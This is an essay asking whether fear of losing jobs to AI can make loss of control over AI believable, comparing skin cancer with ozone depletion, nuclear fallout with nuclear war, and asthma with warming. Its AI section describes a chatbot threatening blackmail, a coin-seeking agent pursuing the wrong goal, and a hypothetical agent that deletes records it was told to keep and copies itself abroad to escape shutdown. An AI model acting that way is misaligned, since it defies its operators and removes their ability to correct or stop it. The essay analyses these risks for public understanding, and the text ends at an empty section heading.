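# Can fear of losing a job to AI make loss of control over AI believable? The comparison with skin cancer and ozone loss

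## Ozone loss, skin cancer and two fears about AI

The ozone layer is a thin spread of gas high in the atmosphere that absorbs much of the Sun's ultraviolet-B light, which burns skin. In the 1970s and 1980s, scientists found that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), manufactured gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying it. Ozone loss threatened to cause more skin cancer, a disease people already knew and could imagine getting. It also threatened crops, ocean life and whole ecosystems, a kind of damage almost nobody had experienced. In 1987 governments agreed to limit CFCs, and the ozone layer is now slowly recovering.

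Many people fear that AI will take their jobs. Some researchers fear the much larger danger that people will lose the ability to correct or stop AI systems at all. According to one argument, anyone who wants the public to believe in the larger danger should not count on the fear for jobs to make it believable, as skin cancer did for ozone loss. The reason given is that ultraviolet light connected skin cancer to ozone loss, whereas job loss and loss of control come about in different ways.

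A *felt harm* is one that people have suffered or can easily picture happening to themselves. A *catastrophic harm* is one that has not yet happened and would affect a whole society or humanity. The argument is about when a felt harm can make people believe in a catastrophic one.

### How a spray can affects skin and plankton

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of the usual two. About 90% of it lies in the stratosphere, which begins 10 to 15 kilometres up and ends at about 50. Even near its peak concentration there, air contains only a few thousand ozone molecules for every billion molecules of air, according to *Twenty Questions and Answers About the Ozone Layer* (Salawitch, McBride and colleagues, 2023).

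CFCs reach the stratosphere because they hardly react with anything lower down. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) explains in *How do emissions of halogen source gases lead to stratospheric ozone depletion?* that the gases do not dissolve readily in rain or snow, so they build up near the ground until slow air motion carries them upward. In the stratosphere, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and sets off the reactions that free their chlorine. Their low reactivity made CFCs good refrigerants, but it also makes ozone loss slow to end, since the main ozone-destroying gases last from about one year to about a hundred.

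Free chlorine then destroys ozone in a loop of two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, a chlorine atom pulls one oxygen atom off an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen and a molecule of chlorine monoxide. In the second, the chlorine monoxide reacts with a loose oxygen atom. The two oxygen atoms pair up, and the chlorine atom is free to destroy another ozone molecule. Chlorine is therefore a catalyst, a substance that drives a reaction without being used up. NOAA's *What are the chlorine and bromine reactions that destroy stratospheric ozone?* reports that one chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere, so a fairly small amount of manufactured gas can thin a layer that surrounds the planet.

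Ozone breaks down faster over the poles. During the cold polar winter, clouds form in the stratosphere, and reactions on their surfaces greatly increase the amount of chlorine monoxide. When sunlight returns in spring, it drives further catalytic cycles that can destroy 2 to 3% of the ozone each day. This causes the "ozone hole" over Antarctica, a severe thinning that returns every spring.

When there is less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet-B reaches the ground. NOAA's *Does depletion of the ozone layer increase ground-level ultraviolet radiation?* presents measurements from six sites around the world, which show that when ozone falls by 50%, the UV Index doubles. Weather forecasters use this index for the skin-burning strength of sunlight. At Palmer Station on the Antarctic Peninsula, the maximum UV Index is now about 2.5 times what it was before the ozone hole appeared, and on the worst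 spring days it exceeds anything San Diego gets in spring or early summer. Ultraviolet-B causes sunburn, and too much of it can lead to skin cancer. Ultraviolet exposure is also a risk factor for cataracts. In the seas around Antarctica, the extra ultraviolet has harmed the microscopic plants and animals at the bottom of the food chain. Salawitch and colleagues write that ozone loss also endangers farming and ecosystems on land.

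Ozone loss was small at San Diego's latitude, and NOAA finds the city's ultraviolet levels since 1992 almost indistinguishable from the levels it reconstructed for the period before ozone loss. Skin cancer also tends to appear long after the exposure that causes it, and changes in how people lived had also increased their exposure. So most of the skin cancer that Americans had seen by the 1980s must have come from ordinary sunlight, and ozone loss threatened to cause more of it.

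### From a prediction to a treaty

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted from chemistry that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, though nobody had yet observed the damage. In 1985, scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole, a loss far more severe than they had expected. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention that same year, a framework for cooperation on research and protective measures. On 16 September 1987, they signed the Montreal Protocol, which controls the production and consumption of CFCs and similar chemicals. At the time, researchers were still working out what had caused the hole. The studies that traced it to chlorine and bromine ran from 1985 to 1989, according to NOAA's timeline. Later amendments tightened the limits, and permitted production of CFCs ended in January 2010, apart from a few very small exemptions.

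Newman et al. (2009), in *The World Avoided*, simulated a world without the treaty, in which ozone-destroying chemicals kept increasing by 3% a year. According to NASA Earth Observatory, by 2065 the simulated world had lost 67% of its ozone compared with the 1970s, and ultraviolet light at the ground had doubled in intensity. Part of the loss was a runaway effect, in which changes in air circulation cooled the tropical stratosphere until it formed clouds that today occur only near the poles, and these led to the rapid ozone destruction seen there. Richard Stolarski, one of the scientists behind the simulation, cautioned that the exact quantities might be off, though the basic result was clear. The scenario also assumes that nobody reacts for ninety years, which is hard to believe when sunlight is getting steadily more dangerous. It is best read as showing where the 1974 trend in CFCs would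 have led if it had continued, rather than as a forecast of what people would have done.

*Protecting the ozone layer is delivering vast health benefits*, from the US University Corporation for Atmospheric Research, reports a modelling estimate that the treaty will prevent about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths in the United States among people born between 1890 and 2100.

The ozone hole has not closed. NOAA (2026) reported in November that this year's hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, because an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind around Antarctica, held more cold air in place. The hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 levels. The long-term recovery is still on course. The World Meteorological Organization expects ozone to return to 1980 levels around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045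 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere (*Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*).

### Job displacement, misalignment and loss of control

**Job displacement** is the replacement of human workers by AI systems. A translator loses all or much of their work, for example, when clients start pasting their documents into a chatbot. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites early evidence from online freelance markets that AI has reduced demand for writing and translation, while demand has grown for skills such as machine learning programming. Several studies found falling employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, but research from the United States and Denmark found no link between AI and employment overall. This mixed evidence does not matter much to the argument, because a harm that people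 can easily imagine is a felt harm even if it is not widespread.

**Misalignment** is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. An early version of one leading chatbot told a user that it could blackmail, threaten and hack them, though nobody at the company had wanted it to say such things. In an experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same spot during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to that spot rather than to collect the coin, and nobody could have told the difference during training.

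**Loss of control** is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their intentions. There are no everyday cases, but in a hypothetical one, a company lets an AI agent run its servers. The staff notice that it is deleting records they told it to keep and try to shut it down, but the agent has already copied itself to machines in other countries and keeps running there. That would be bad for one company, but the fear concerns far more capable systems with access to things that everyone depends on. Some experts think the outcome could be as bad as human extinction, while others consider any such catastrophe implausible.

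Misalignment and loss of control are easy to confuse. A misaligned chatbot that its makers can switch off is a nuisance, and most known cases of misalignment are of that sort. Bengio and colleagues say that misalignment makes loss of control more likely, but that a system would also need the abilities to escape oversight and a setting that let it do so.

Even specialists lack a common, clear definition of loss of control, according to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A single model that people can't reliably shut down could meet that description. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's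 control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Loss of control becomes a catastrophic harm in the sense used here only toward the severe end of this range.

### The argument in four premises

By *mechanism* the argument means the chain of causes by which a harm comes about. It then goes:

1. Skin cancer and ozone collapse came through one mechanism.
2. That is why fear of skin cancer made ozone collapse credible.
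3. Job loss and loss of control come through different mechanisms.
4. So fear of job loss cannot make loss of control credible in the same way.

The last line is the conclusion, but it can be false even if the other three are true, so it is worth treating as a premise too. A critic can challenge any one of the four without disputing the others.

The claim about ozone (1) rests on chemistry and biology, and it looks solid for ultraviolet-B. A critic could still cite San Diego and object that if ordinary sunshine caused nearly all the skin cancer people knew, the disease and the ozone collapse shared only the last link in the causal chain. Anyone making the comparison would then have to say how much overlap is enough.

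Premise 2 is about why people believed in ozone loss, so we can test it only against the record of public reaction, not with chemistry. People may have believed it because they trusted the scientists, or because giving up spray cans was easy.

Premise 3 depends largely on which kind of loss of control is meant. Bengio and colleagues list loss of control among the risks from malfunctions, and the effects on jobs among "systemic risks", which come from the wide use of AI across society. That fits the premise well. But they also distinguish active loss of control, where AI systems undermine human oversight, from a passive kind, where people lose control because they rely so heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions. The passive kind is much more like job displacement, and a critic who has it in mind will not grant that the mechanisms differ.

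Even if a shared mechanism did make ozone loss credible, something else might have done so too. A translator who loses work to a chatbot might conclude that AI is more capable than she had supposed, and so think loss of control more likely, without any shared mechanism. The words "in the same way" protect the argument from this objection but weaken its conclusion. Read strictly, the conclusion rules out only one way the first fear could lead to the second belief. People who want to use the argument against campaigns built on job fears need the stronger conclusion that fear for jobs does little or nothing for belief in loss of control, and the four lines alone do not establish it.

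*Credibility* is how likely people think a threat is, and *salience* is how much attention they give it compared with other matters. Both differ from willingness to act, and the three often don't go together. Many smokers are sure that smoking kills, but seldom think about it and go on smoking. In 1975 a shopper could have seriously doubted the ozone warning and still switched to a roll-on deodorant, because switching was easy. An illustrator who has lost commissions to AI might talk about AI every day and vote for strict laws on it, but still regard loss of control as science fiction. The argument concerns only credibility, so a poll in which people who fear for their jobs also want AI regulated is not evidence against it unless those people also think loss of control is more likely.

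Whether job loss is good evidence for loss of control is separate from whether fear of job loss changes people's belief in it. Someone who is laid off might become far more afraid of runaway AI without learning anything about how likely it is. A layoff might also be a real sign of how capable AI systems have become, yet change nobody's mind.

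## What it means for a small harm and a catastrophe to share a cause

The argument about AI requires a narrower relation than a shared cause, because almost any two harms share a cause if one looks far enough back. For example, neither skin cancer nor traffic accidents would exist without the Sun.

A felt harm and a catastrophic harm have *causal continuity* when they come through the same mechanism and differ mainly in scale. More of the same cause is then enough to produce the catastrophe, without any different kind of event in between. People also call two harms "linked" when they are related in other ways, three of which are easy to mistake for causal continuity.

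### Four relations between a small harm and a large one

In causal continuity, a larger dose goes through the same steps:

heavy rain → the river rises over its banks → flooded cellars

much heavier rain → the river rises further over its banks → a drowned town

Sometimes the small harm is instead a step toward the large one:

a dropped match → a burning shed → a burning town

When a small harm and a catastrophe share a cause, treating the small harm alone doesn't prevent the catastrophe. Pumping out a flooded cellar, for example, does nothing to hold back the river that flooded it and could flood the whole town. This differs from a case where the small harm causes the catastrophe, such as a shed fire that would spread to the town if no one put it out.

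Two harms can also be separate effects of a common cause:

gnawed grain sacks ← rats → plague

Rats eat grain and rats spread plague, but a gnawed sack never made anyone ill.

Or the two harms may have nothing in common except a name:

malicious code → a wiped laptop

a new strain of influenza → a pandemic

People call the culprit a virus in both cases, yet a world without computers would still have pandemics.

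### Three tests

Three questions help to tell these relations apart.

1. The dose test: would more of what causes the felt harm bring the catastrophe?
2. The removal test: would removing that cause prevent both?
3. The evidence test: does seeing the felt harm confirm a link that the catastrophe needs?

The wiped laptop and the pandemic fail all three. The flooded cellar and the drowned town pass all three, since anyone who has bailed out a cellar knows that heavy rain can also make the river overflow. The burning shed passes too, but unlike with the cellar, stopping the small harm would itself stop the large one.

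The rats are a harder case. More rats make plague more likely, and killing them all would protect both the grain and the farmer, so the rats pass the dose and removal tests. But a farmer who finds gnawed sacks learns only that there are rats in the barn. Plague also requires that rats infect people, and the sacks are no evidence of that. A common cause can therefore pass the dose and removal tests but fail the evidence test, which matters most for an argument about what people believe.

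### Ozone under the three tests

Written out in the same way, the ozone case has two chains that meet near the end:

spray cans → chlorine in the stratosphere → less ozone → more ultraviolet at the ground → more skin cancer, and damage to crops and plankton

ordinary sunlight → ultraviolet at the ground → skin cancer

Skin cancer and the catastrophe of ozone collapse are related because both harms depend on ultraviolet light. Skin cancer does not lead to the catastrophe. If doctors had cured every case, the plankton would have been no better off.

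A small harm and a catastrophe share a cause if a larger dose of what causes the harm would cause the catastrophe. Ultraviolet radiation meets this test because it causes skin cancer, and the far higher levels in the simulated world without the Montreal Protocol would have been a disaster.

The result of the removal test depends on what counts as the cause. Removing ultraviolet light would prevent both harms, but nobody can do that. Governments could phase out CFCs, and doing so prevented the catastrophe and the additional skin cancers it would have caused. It did not prevent nearly all the skin cancer people already knew about, because that came from ordinary sunlight. A sunhat protects its wearer from skin cancer but would not protect a field of wheat from the extra ultraviolet light that ozone loss lets through.

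On the evidence test, someone whose uncle had a skin tumour removed after forty years of farm work had good reason to believe the last link in the chain from spray can to catastrophe, that ultraviolet light harms people. The tumour was no evidence for the first link, that the CFCs in spray cans destroy ozone, because the uncle would have had it even if CFCs were harmless. For that link, the public had to rely on chemists and, after 1985, on ozone measurements over Antarctica.

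This helps answer the question the San Diego example raised, of how much of the causal chain two harms must share. Which links they share matters more than how many, because confirming one link provides no evidence for the others.

From ultraviolet onward, the small harm and the catastrophe are almost perfectly continuous for human health, because a world with ten times as much skin cancer has more of a familiar harm. The continuity is looser for ecosystems. The death of plankton is a different kind of harm, and knowing that sunlight gives people tumours is weaker evidence that it kills microscopic sea life. One could fairly describe skin cancer and dying plankton as two effects of a common cause.

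The first premise of the argument should therefore be roughly that familiar skin cancer and the damage threatened by ozone loss both came from ultraviolet light harming living things, and differed mainly in how much ultraviolet there was and how many species it reached. This version is true, and it is more modest than "skin cancer and ozone collapse came through one mechanism" because it leaves out how chemicals from spray cans destroy ozone and let more ultraviolet reach the ground.

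### Fallout from nuclear tests and nuclear war

In the 1950s and early 1960s, the nuclear powers tested many of their bombs in the open air. The explosions threw up radioactive dust, which came down as fallout. It contained strontium-90, which is chemically similar to calcium, so the body builds it into bones and teeth. According to UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity*, fallout from Nevada blew east toward St. Louis, where rain and snow carried it onto pastures, and it reached children through milk.

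Scientists and physicians in St. Louis measured this by asking parents for their children's baby teeth. The 1961 paper *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth* reports on 20,439 of them, collected in 1959 and 1960. Teeth and bones that grow in the same conditions take up strontium-90 and calcium in the same ratio, so researchers could test shed teeth instead of bone, which they couldn't take from living children. Bottle-fed children had more strontium-90 in their teeth than breast-fed children, as expected if much of it came from cow's milk. St. Louis children born in 1963 had 50 times as much as those born in 1950.

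Parents could easily imagine strontium in a tooth leading to illness. In *From Activism to Apathy*, a history of American attitudes to nuclear weapons, Boyer (1984) recounts how Linus Pauling, Barry Commoner and other scientists warned of leukaemia, bone cancer and lasting genetic damage. In 1954, fallout from an American test in the Pacific had reached Japanese fishermen 85 miles away, and Boyer writes of illness and death among them. By the end of the decade the country was in "a full-blown fallout scare".

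Nuclear war was the catastrophic harm, and its relation to fallout is hard to classify:

nuclear weapons → tests in the open air → fallout → strontium-90 in milk → cancer in children

nuclear weapons → a crisis or an accident → war → blast, fire and fallout → mass death

The strontium in a child's tooth and a nuclear catastrophe pass the dose test if the catastrophe is a poisoned planet, but not if it is a war. In the 1959 film *On the Beach*, a distant war has already happened, and the doomed Australians choose suicide over death from radioactivity. If the world ends that way, the strontium is a very small dose of the same thing. But no number of nuclear tests adds up to a war. Somebody has to launch the missiles, on purpose or by mistake, and nothing like that happens as fallout travels from the Nevada test site into milk.

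Fallout did confirm that a nuclear explosion can harm people far away from it. Hiroshima had already left little doubt that the bombs kill. But people could still reasonably doubt whether any government would start a nuclear war, and radioactive milk was no evidence about that. So fallout and nuclear war had a common cause, the weapons, and their causal chains also shared a final step, in which explosions harm people far away.

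The removal test is unusually informative here because governments carried out half of it. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allowed them underground. The three countries stopped exploding bombs in the open air, but some fallout continued. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders*, France and China did not sign, China tested in the atmosphere until 1980, and sloppy underground tests leaked radiation, most of all at a Soviet site in what is now Kazakhstan.

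The test ban treaty reduced fallout but left the weapons in place. Boyer reports that the United States carried out more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before, some of them fifty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. It also developed missiles that could each carry up to sixteen separately aimed warheads. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, removed the cause of ozone loss and left most skin cancer in place. If people had believed in nuclear war because they feared fallout, that belief should have faded as fallout did.

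### What happened to public concern after 1963

Attention to nuclear weapons collapsed. In 1959, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965 only 16% did, and the subject soon disappeared from the list. Boyer also found a steep drop in magazine articles about nuclear weapons. The Student Peace Union, which had drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions, attracted 25 in the spring of 1964 and disbanded. Student organisers who went into poor neighbourhoods around then found that people there cared much more about garbage collection than about the arms race.

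All of this concerns salience, but credibility changed differently. *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith, 2003) collects Gallup polls that asked Americans whether they thought a world war was likely within five years. In September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, 53% said yes. In April 1963 only 24% did. The treaty came four months later, so it cannot explain the fall. By June 1965, when far less fallout was expected, the figure had risen to 34%.

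In three polls in 1959, between 19% and 31% of respondents expected a world war within five years, at a time when nearly two-thirds called war the most urgent problem. In 1965 slightly more people expected a war, but only a quarter as many called it the most urgent problem. The question about expecting a war did not mention nuclear weapons, but this probably matters little. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reports that in surveys since 1946, between 63% and 79% of Americans believed that any major war would be nuclear.

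The timing in 1959 is even harder to reconcile with the idea that fallout made war believable. Strontium-90 was turning up in wheat and milk that year, and at the end of August the *Saturday Evening Post* began a two-part feature, "Fallout: The Silent Killer". In Gallup's August poll, 19% expected a world war within five years, the lowest figure in the series.

Belief in war did follow the news about relations between the great powers. *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War* (Mueller, 1979) compared the answers to such questions with the amount of threatening and conciliatory behaviour reported on the front page of the *New York Times*. Threats and troop movements tended to raise the expectation of war, and conciliatory moves tended to lower it. We would expect this if people were looking for evidence on the link that was in doubt, which was whether somebody would start a war. The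 1965 rise also fits, since the United States had sharply escalated the war in Vietnam that February.

Attention to a danger and belief in it could even move in opposite directions within a few days. Pollsters interviewed residents of two Illinois communities in spring 1962 and again at the end of October, as the Cuban missile crisis was ending. The share who had thought about the atomic bomb or fallout in the past week rose from 28% to 65%. Yet Smith reports that 45% thought the Cuban situation had made war with Russia less likely, and only 28% thought it had made war more likely.

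Evidence on belief after the treaty is thin, partly because pollsters also lost interest. Mueller counts some 200 poll questions on the likelihood of war since 1944, but hardly any after 1963. He also warns that small changes in wording can change the answers a lot, so only answers to the same question are worth comparing. Even with that caution, two later polls show that the belief had not died out. In the spring of 1976, when hardly anyone was campaigning about the bomb, 43% of Americans expected their country to fight in a world war within ten years. At the end of 1983, three years after the last open-air nuclear test, 52% put the chance of a world war within ten years at even or higher, according to *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*.

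Fiske reviewed more than fifty studies and concluded that beliefs about nuclear war had changed remarkably little in four decades. That seems right about what people thought such a war would be like, but it is hard to accept about how likely they thought it was, since the share of people telling Gallup they expected a war within five years fell from 76% in March 1951 to 19% in August 1959. Her evidence on worry is more useful here. People in a Pittsburgh survey put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at about one in three, and most Americans did not expect to survive one, but they seldom thought about it.

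The end of fallout may explain part of the loss of attention. One of Boyer's reasons for the decline is that the danger felt less immediate once the tests had gone underground and there was little left to see. In 1967 the psychiatrist Jerome Frank observed that nuclear missiles "cannot be seen, felt, tasted, or smelled". But Boyer gives four other reasons. Treaties gave an appearance of progress, and relations with the Soviet Union really had improved. Publicity for nuclear power made the atom seem less threatening. Strategists offered the comforting theory that the weapons existed only to deter. And Vietnam drew news coverage and activists away from the nuclear issue. In 1969, when Gallup asked for the two or three most important problems, 63% mentioned Vietnam and 2% the danger of nuclear war. All of this happened within a few years, so the polls cannot separate the effect of cleaner milk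 from the effects of these other changes.

The fallout scare may also have been smaller than historians usually suppose. Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, reviewed the surveys and found that the share of the public who could explain fallout rose from 17% in 1955 to 56% in 1961. Yet in 1961, 61% did not think there was enough of it in the air to be dangerous at the time. Only about 10 to 20% gave fallout as their reason for wanting to stop the tests or for supporting a treaty. When Gallup asked open-ended questions about the country's most important problem in 1959, between 1% and 3% named nuclear testing. People worried far more about war than about fallout, which is not what one would expect if the fear of fallout had been sustaining the fear of war.

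Graham's figures also make fallout a weaker test of the argument, because many Americans barely felt it as a harm. Nor do the polls show whether the people who worried about fallout were the same people who expected a war. Fallout probably helped keep nuclear weapons in the news while it lasted, but there is little sign that it made nuclear war more believable.

The revival of the late 1970s complicates this. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* attributes it to radioactive contamination from nuclear power plants, along with the end of the Vietnam War and the return of Cold War tension. A leaking reactor has even less to do with nuclear war than fallout from a test does. Both involve radioactivity and the word "nuclear", but leaks would not start a war, so if they did help to revive fear of the bomb, they did so without causal continuity.

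### Coal smoke, asthma and warming

A coal-fired power station gives off soot and sulphur dioxide, which irritate the airways and can bring on asthma attacks. It also gives off carbon dioxide, which warms the planet:

asthma attacks ← soot and sulphur dioxide ← burning coal → carbon dioxide → global warming

The two harms share a cause, the burning of coal, but no later step. Burning more coal worsens both, and closing the power station would end its contribution to both, so the pair passes the dose and removal tests. But if the owners fitted equipment that cleans the soot and sulphur out of the smoke, the children downwind would breathe more easily and carbon dioxide emissions would stay the same. The planet might even warm slightly faster, because sulphur particles in the air reflect some sunlight back into space.

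A power station can contribute to both asthma and global warming, but the asthma isn't evidence of the warming. A doctor could treat asthmatic children who live near the station for thirty years and learn a great deal about how smoke affects lungs, but nothing about whether carbon dioxide traps heat. People who want the station closed can still honestly mention both harms, since closing it would reduce both.

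## What skin cancer did for belief in ozone loss and in global warming

The second premise of the argument about AI is the historical claim that fear of skin cancer made ozone collapse credible. The ideal test would be a series of polls from the 1970s in which Americans said how likely they thought ozone loss was, before and after they heard about skin cancer. Without such polls, we have to rely on indirect evidence from sales figures, newspaper counts, cabinet papers and a few polls about concern.

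### The spray-can boycott

Americans first argued about the ozone layer in the early 1970s, during a debate over supersonic airliners, according to *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion*. Scientists had linked ozone loss to skin cancer by 1971, legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*. So campaigners could already cite skin cancer as a risk when Molina and Rowland published their paper on CFCs in 1974.

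In November 1974 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, asked the US Consumer Product Safety Commission to ban spray cans containing CFCs. Environmental Law Reporter (1975) reported the request under the headline "Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges". In June 1975 Johnson Wax, the country's fifth-largest maker of aerosol sprays, announced that it would stop using CFCs, and Oregon became the first state to ban them in sprays. The Commission rejected the NRDC's petition a month later for lack of evidence that CFCs harmed ozone, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. *The Skeptics vs. the Ozone Hole* says that DuPont, which made a quarter of the world's CFCs, bought full-page newspaper advertisements that year to argue that the case against them was unproven.

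Meanwhile Americans were using far less CFC gas. World use of CFCs had grown by about 10% a year until 1974, then fell by about 15% in a single year, which Resources for the Future's *Aerosol Sprays* attributes to "adverse publicity". The whole fall took place in the United States, which accounted for about half of world use, so American use must have dropped by about 30%. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) reports that the gas released from American aerosols fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, a drop of 41% before the federal ban took effect. Warning labels cannot explain much of this, because the government required them only on products shipped after October 1977, as CPSC announced that year.

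Sunstein goes further and writes that consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. That may be true, but the EPA figures don't show it. They measure gas use, which would also fall if manufacturers changed propellants and shoppers bought as many cans as before. The agency noted that many producers had already switched to other gases or to pumps. The American economy was also in recession until early 1975, which could have reduced sales. Some of the 41% drop was certainly due to people avoiding aerosols because of what they had heard about ozone, but nobody can say how much.

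The episode is good evidence for the premise because people had observed so little at the time. Scientists estimated that past emissions had destroyed about half a percent of the ozone layer, too little to detect when natural swings were as large as 5% in either direction. Shoppers were responding to a prediction made from laboratory chemistry and computer models. Sunstein says they did so because skin cancer is easy to picture and spray cans are easy to do without. In *Ozone Depletion Revisited*, the law professor Robert Rabin, who had worked at the EPA, thought the theory caused real concern only once people connected it with ultraviolet damage to humans and other living things.

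Sunstein's second reason makes his first harder to establish. Even a doubtful shopper could easily switch, so the boycott is as consistent with widespread half-belief as with belief. Resources for the Future's *Spray Cans and Ozone Depletion* described the threat as having "doubtless" drawn more than its fair share of disbelievers, although that is one writer's impression, not a count.

Ozone loss did not stay near the top of people's worries either. Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* summarises a United Nations history that found very few newspaper stories about it between 1977 and 1985. The *New York Times* ran about 20 in 1982, but ten leading newspapers together printed fewer than that in every other year of the period. In an American poll taken in December 1987 and January 1988, just after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol, ozone loss ranked fourteenth among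 28 environmental problems. Fewer than half of the respondents expressed "serious concern" about it, and respondents worried more about farm runoff and contaminated tap water.

Pielke takes this as evidence that governments can act without strong public pressure, and he seems right about that. The poll weakens the premise that skin cancer made people believe in ozone loss, but it doesn't refute it. It measured how important people considered the problem, and people can believe in a danger that they rank fourteenth. But if skin cancer had made the public especially worried about ozone loss, it would probably have ranked above farm runoff.

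### Shields, holes and hot crises

The best-known explanation of why the public became interested in ozone loss comes from the sociologist Sheldon Ungar. In *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000), he notes that most people learn very little science and asks why ozone was an exception when climate change was not. His answer has two parts.

One part is what Ungar calls a *bridging metaphor*, an image from popular culture that helps people grasp something unfamiliar. People knew from *Star Trek* that a spaceship has an invisible shield, and that enemy fire gets through when the shield fails. According to VICE's *Finding the Right Metaphor for Apocalypse*, journalists described the ozone layer in much the same way, with the Sun's rays as the enemy fire. The other part is a *hot crisis*, a sense of immediate and concrete risk that matters in everyday life, which skin cancer supplied.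 Meira Cartea (2016) argues in *Is There a Hole in the Ozone Layer of Your Climate Change?* that the two reinforced each other, because a hole would let harmful rays in to reach someone's skin.

Climate change had no ready-made picture, and its harm seemed neither close nor personal. In an earlier paper, *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem* (1992), Ungar traced how scientists' warnings drew little attention until the American drought of summer 1988, and how attention faded again as memories of the drought did. Lee Thomas, who ran the EPA during the treaty negotiations, similarly told Waxman (2019), in *Reagan Administration Officials at First Dismissed the Ozone Hole. Here's What Changed*, that people could easily visualise a hole in the ozone layer, but that runaway climate change is harder to picture.

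This story is plausible and close to what the argument about AI assumes, but it compares two cases that differ in almost every way. Ozone loss had the better picture and the more personal harm, but it also had cheaper remedies, fewer companies to regulate and far fewer things that people would have to give up. We cannot tell from two cases which of these differences mattered.

Scientists reported the Antarctic hole in 1985, ten years after Americans began giving up spray cans, so the image of a hole cannot have contributed to the boycott, though the image of a shield could have. Ungar also set out to explain public understanding and concern, which differ from credibility. Someone can understand the claim that a shield is failing and still doubt it.

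Skin cancer and the image of ozone as a shield also played different roles. Skin cancer, such as the farm worker's tumour, was evidence that ultraviolet light harms people. The shield image let people imagine the earlier step, in which gas from a can strips away a layer nobody has ever seen. It may have made them more confident in that chemistry, but it was not evidence for it.

A familiar harm can even make the larger one seem tame. The oceanographer David Brooks, in *Wolf!*, an editorial on the ozone hole, complained that people talked about it constantly "in airplanes and back yards" and yet discounted it. Some had noticed that even gloomy forecasts would bring ultraviolet in high latitudes only up to what people near the equator already live with, so they asked what the fuss was about. That is a sensible question from somebody who has grasped the mechanism. When two harms differ mainly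 in scale, people can look up where the new level falls on the old scale, and what they find may reassure them. (The answer is that plankton and crops near the poles have not adapted to equatorial sunlight, but skin cancer gives nobody a reason to think of plankton.)

### Hats and sunglasses

In May 1987, four months before governments signed the Montreal Protocol, newspapers reported that Interior Secretary Donald Hodel had suggested at a cabinet meeting that Americans could wear hats, sunglasses and sun cream. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Hodel Proposal Irks Environmentalists*, Hodel disliked regulation and wanted President Reagan to consider a public awareness campaign as one alternative to limits on CFCs. Environmentalists nicknamed the proposal the "Ray-Ban Plan", and several groups called for Hodel's resignation.

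Hodel's actual words are uncertain. His spokesman did not know them exactly, did not deny that they had stressed protection from the sun, and insisted that Hodel only wanted the president to have several options. TIME's *Don Hodel's Ray-Ban Plan* treated this as a retreat. The White House had little interest, and one official there called the idea "not a serious option".

Hodel's suggestion was sound advice about skin cancer, though. If tumours had been the only reason for a treaty, it would have been a fair alternative, and probably a cheaper one. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council pointed out what it would not protect: "Animals, crops, fish and wildlife aren't going to wear hats and sunglasses." To answer Hodel, campaigners had to bring up the harms that hardly anybody had felt.

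Making a catastrophe credible through a personal harm has a drawback. People who are afraid for themselves look for ways to protect themselves, and some of those ways do nothing to prevent the catastrophe. Sun protection, for example, became a large public cause of its own. *The sun safety metanarrative*, a study of Canadian consensus statements on ultraviolet radiation, describes how health officials turned fairly uncertain research on ozone, sunlight and skin cancer into confident public advice and a daily UV Index.

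Estimates of skin cancer deaths also weakened Hodel's case inside the cabinet. That same month the president's Council of Economic Advisers compared the costs and benefits of cutting CFCs. Its economists, who had begun as sceptics about regulation, counted only the deaths that a freeze and a 20% cut would avoid. Even leaving out cataracts and non-fatal cancers, they found that benefits exceeded costs by about 100 to 1. *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (National Security Archive, 2024) includes the documents. On 18 June Reagan wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." By 24 June he had overruled Hodel and approved every option that the State Department and the EPA supported.

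Surgeons removed a skin cancer from Reagan's nose three months after scientists reported the ozone hole. Waxman reports that George Shultz, then secretary of state, thought the operation and Reagan's love of riding outdoors may have helped him see what ozone loss meant. If so, Reagan is an example of skin cancer making ozone loss easier to believe in. But Shultz was guessing what Reagan had thought some thirty years earlier, and Reagan still had no settled view of the treaty almost two years after the operation. Thomas remembered him as supportive, especially once it was clear that business backed the treaty.

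### What else could explain the response

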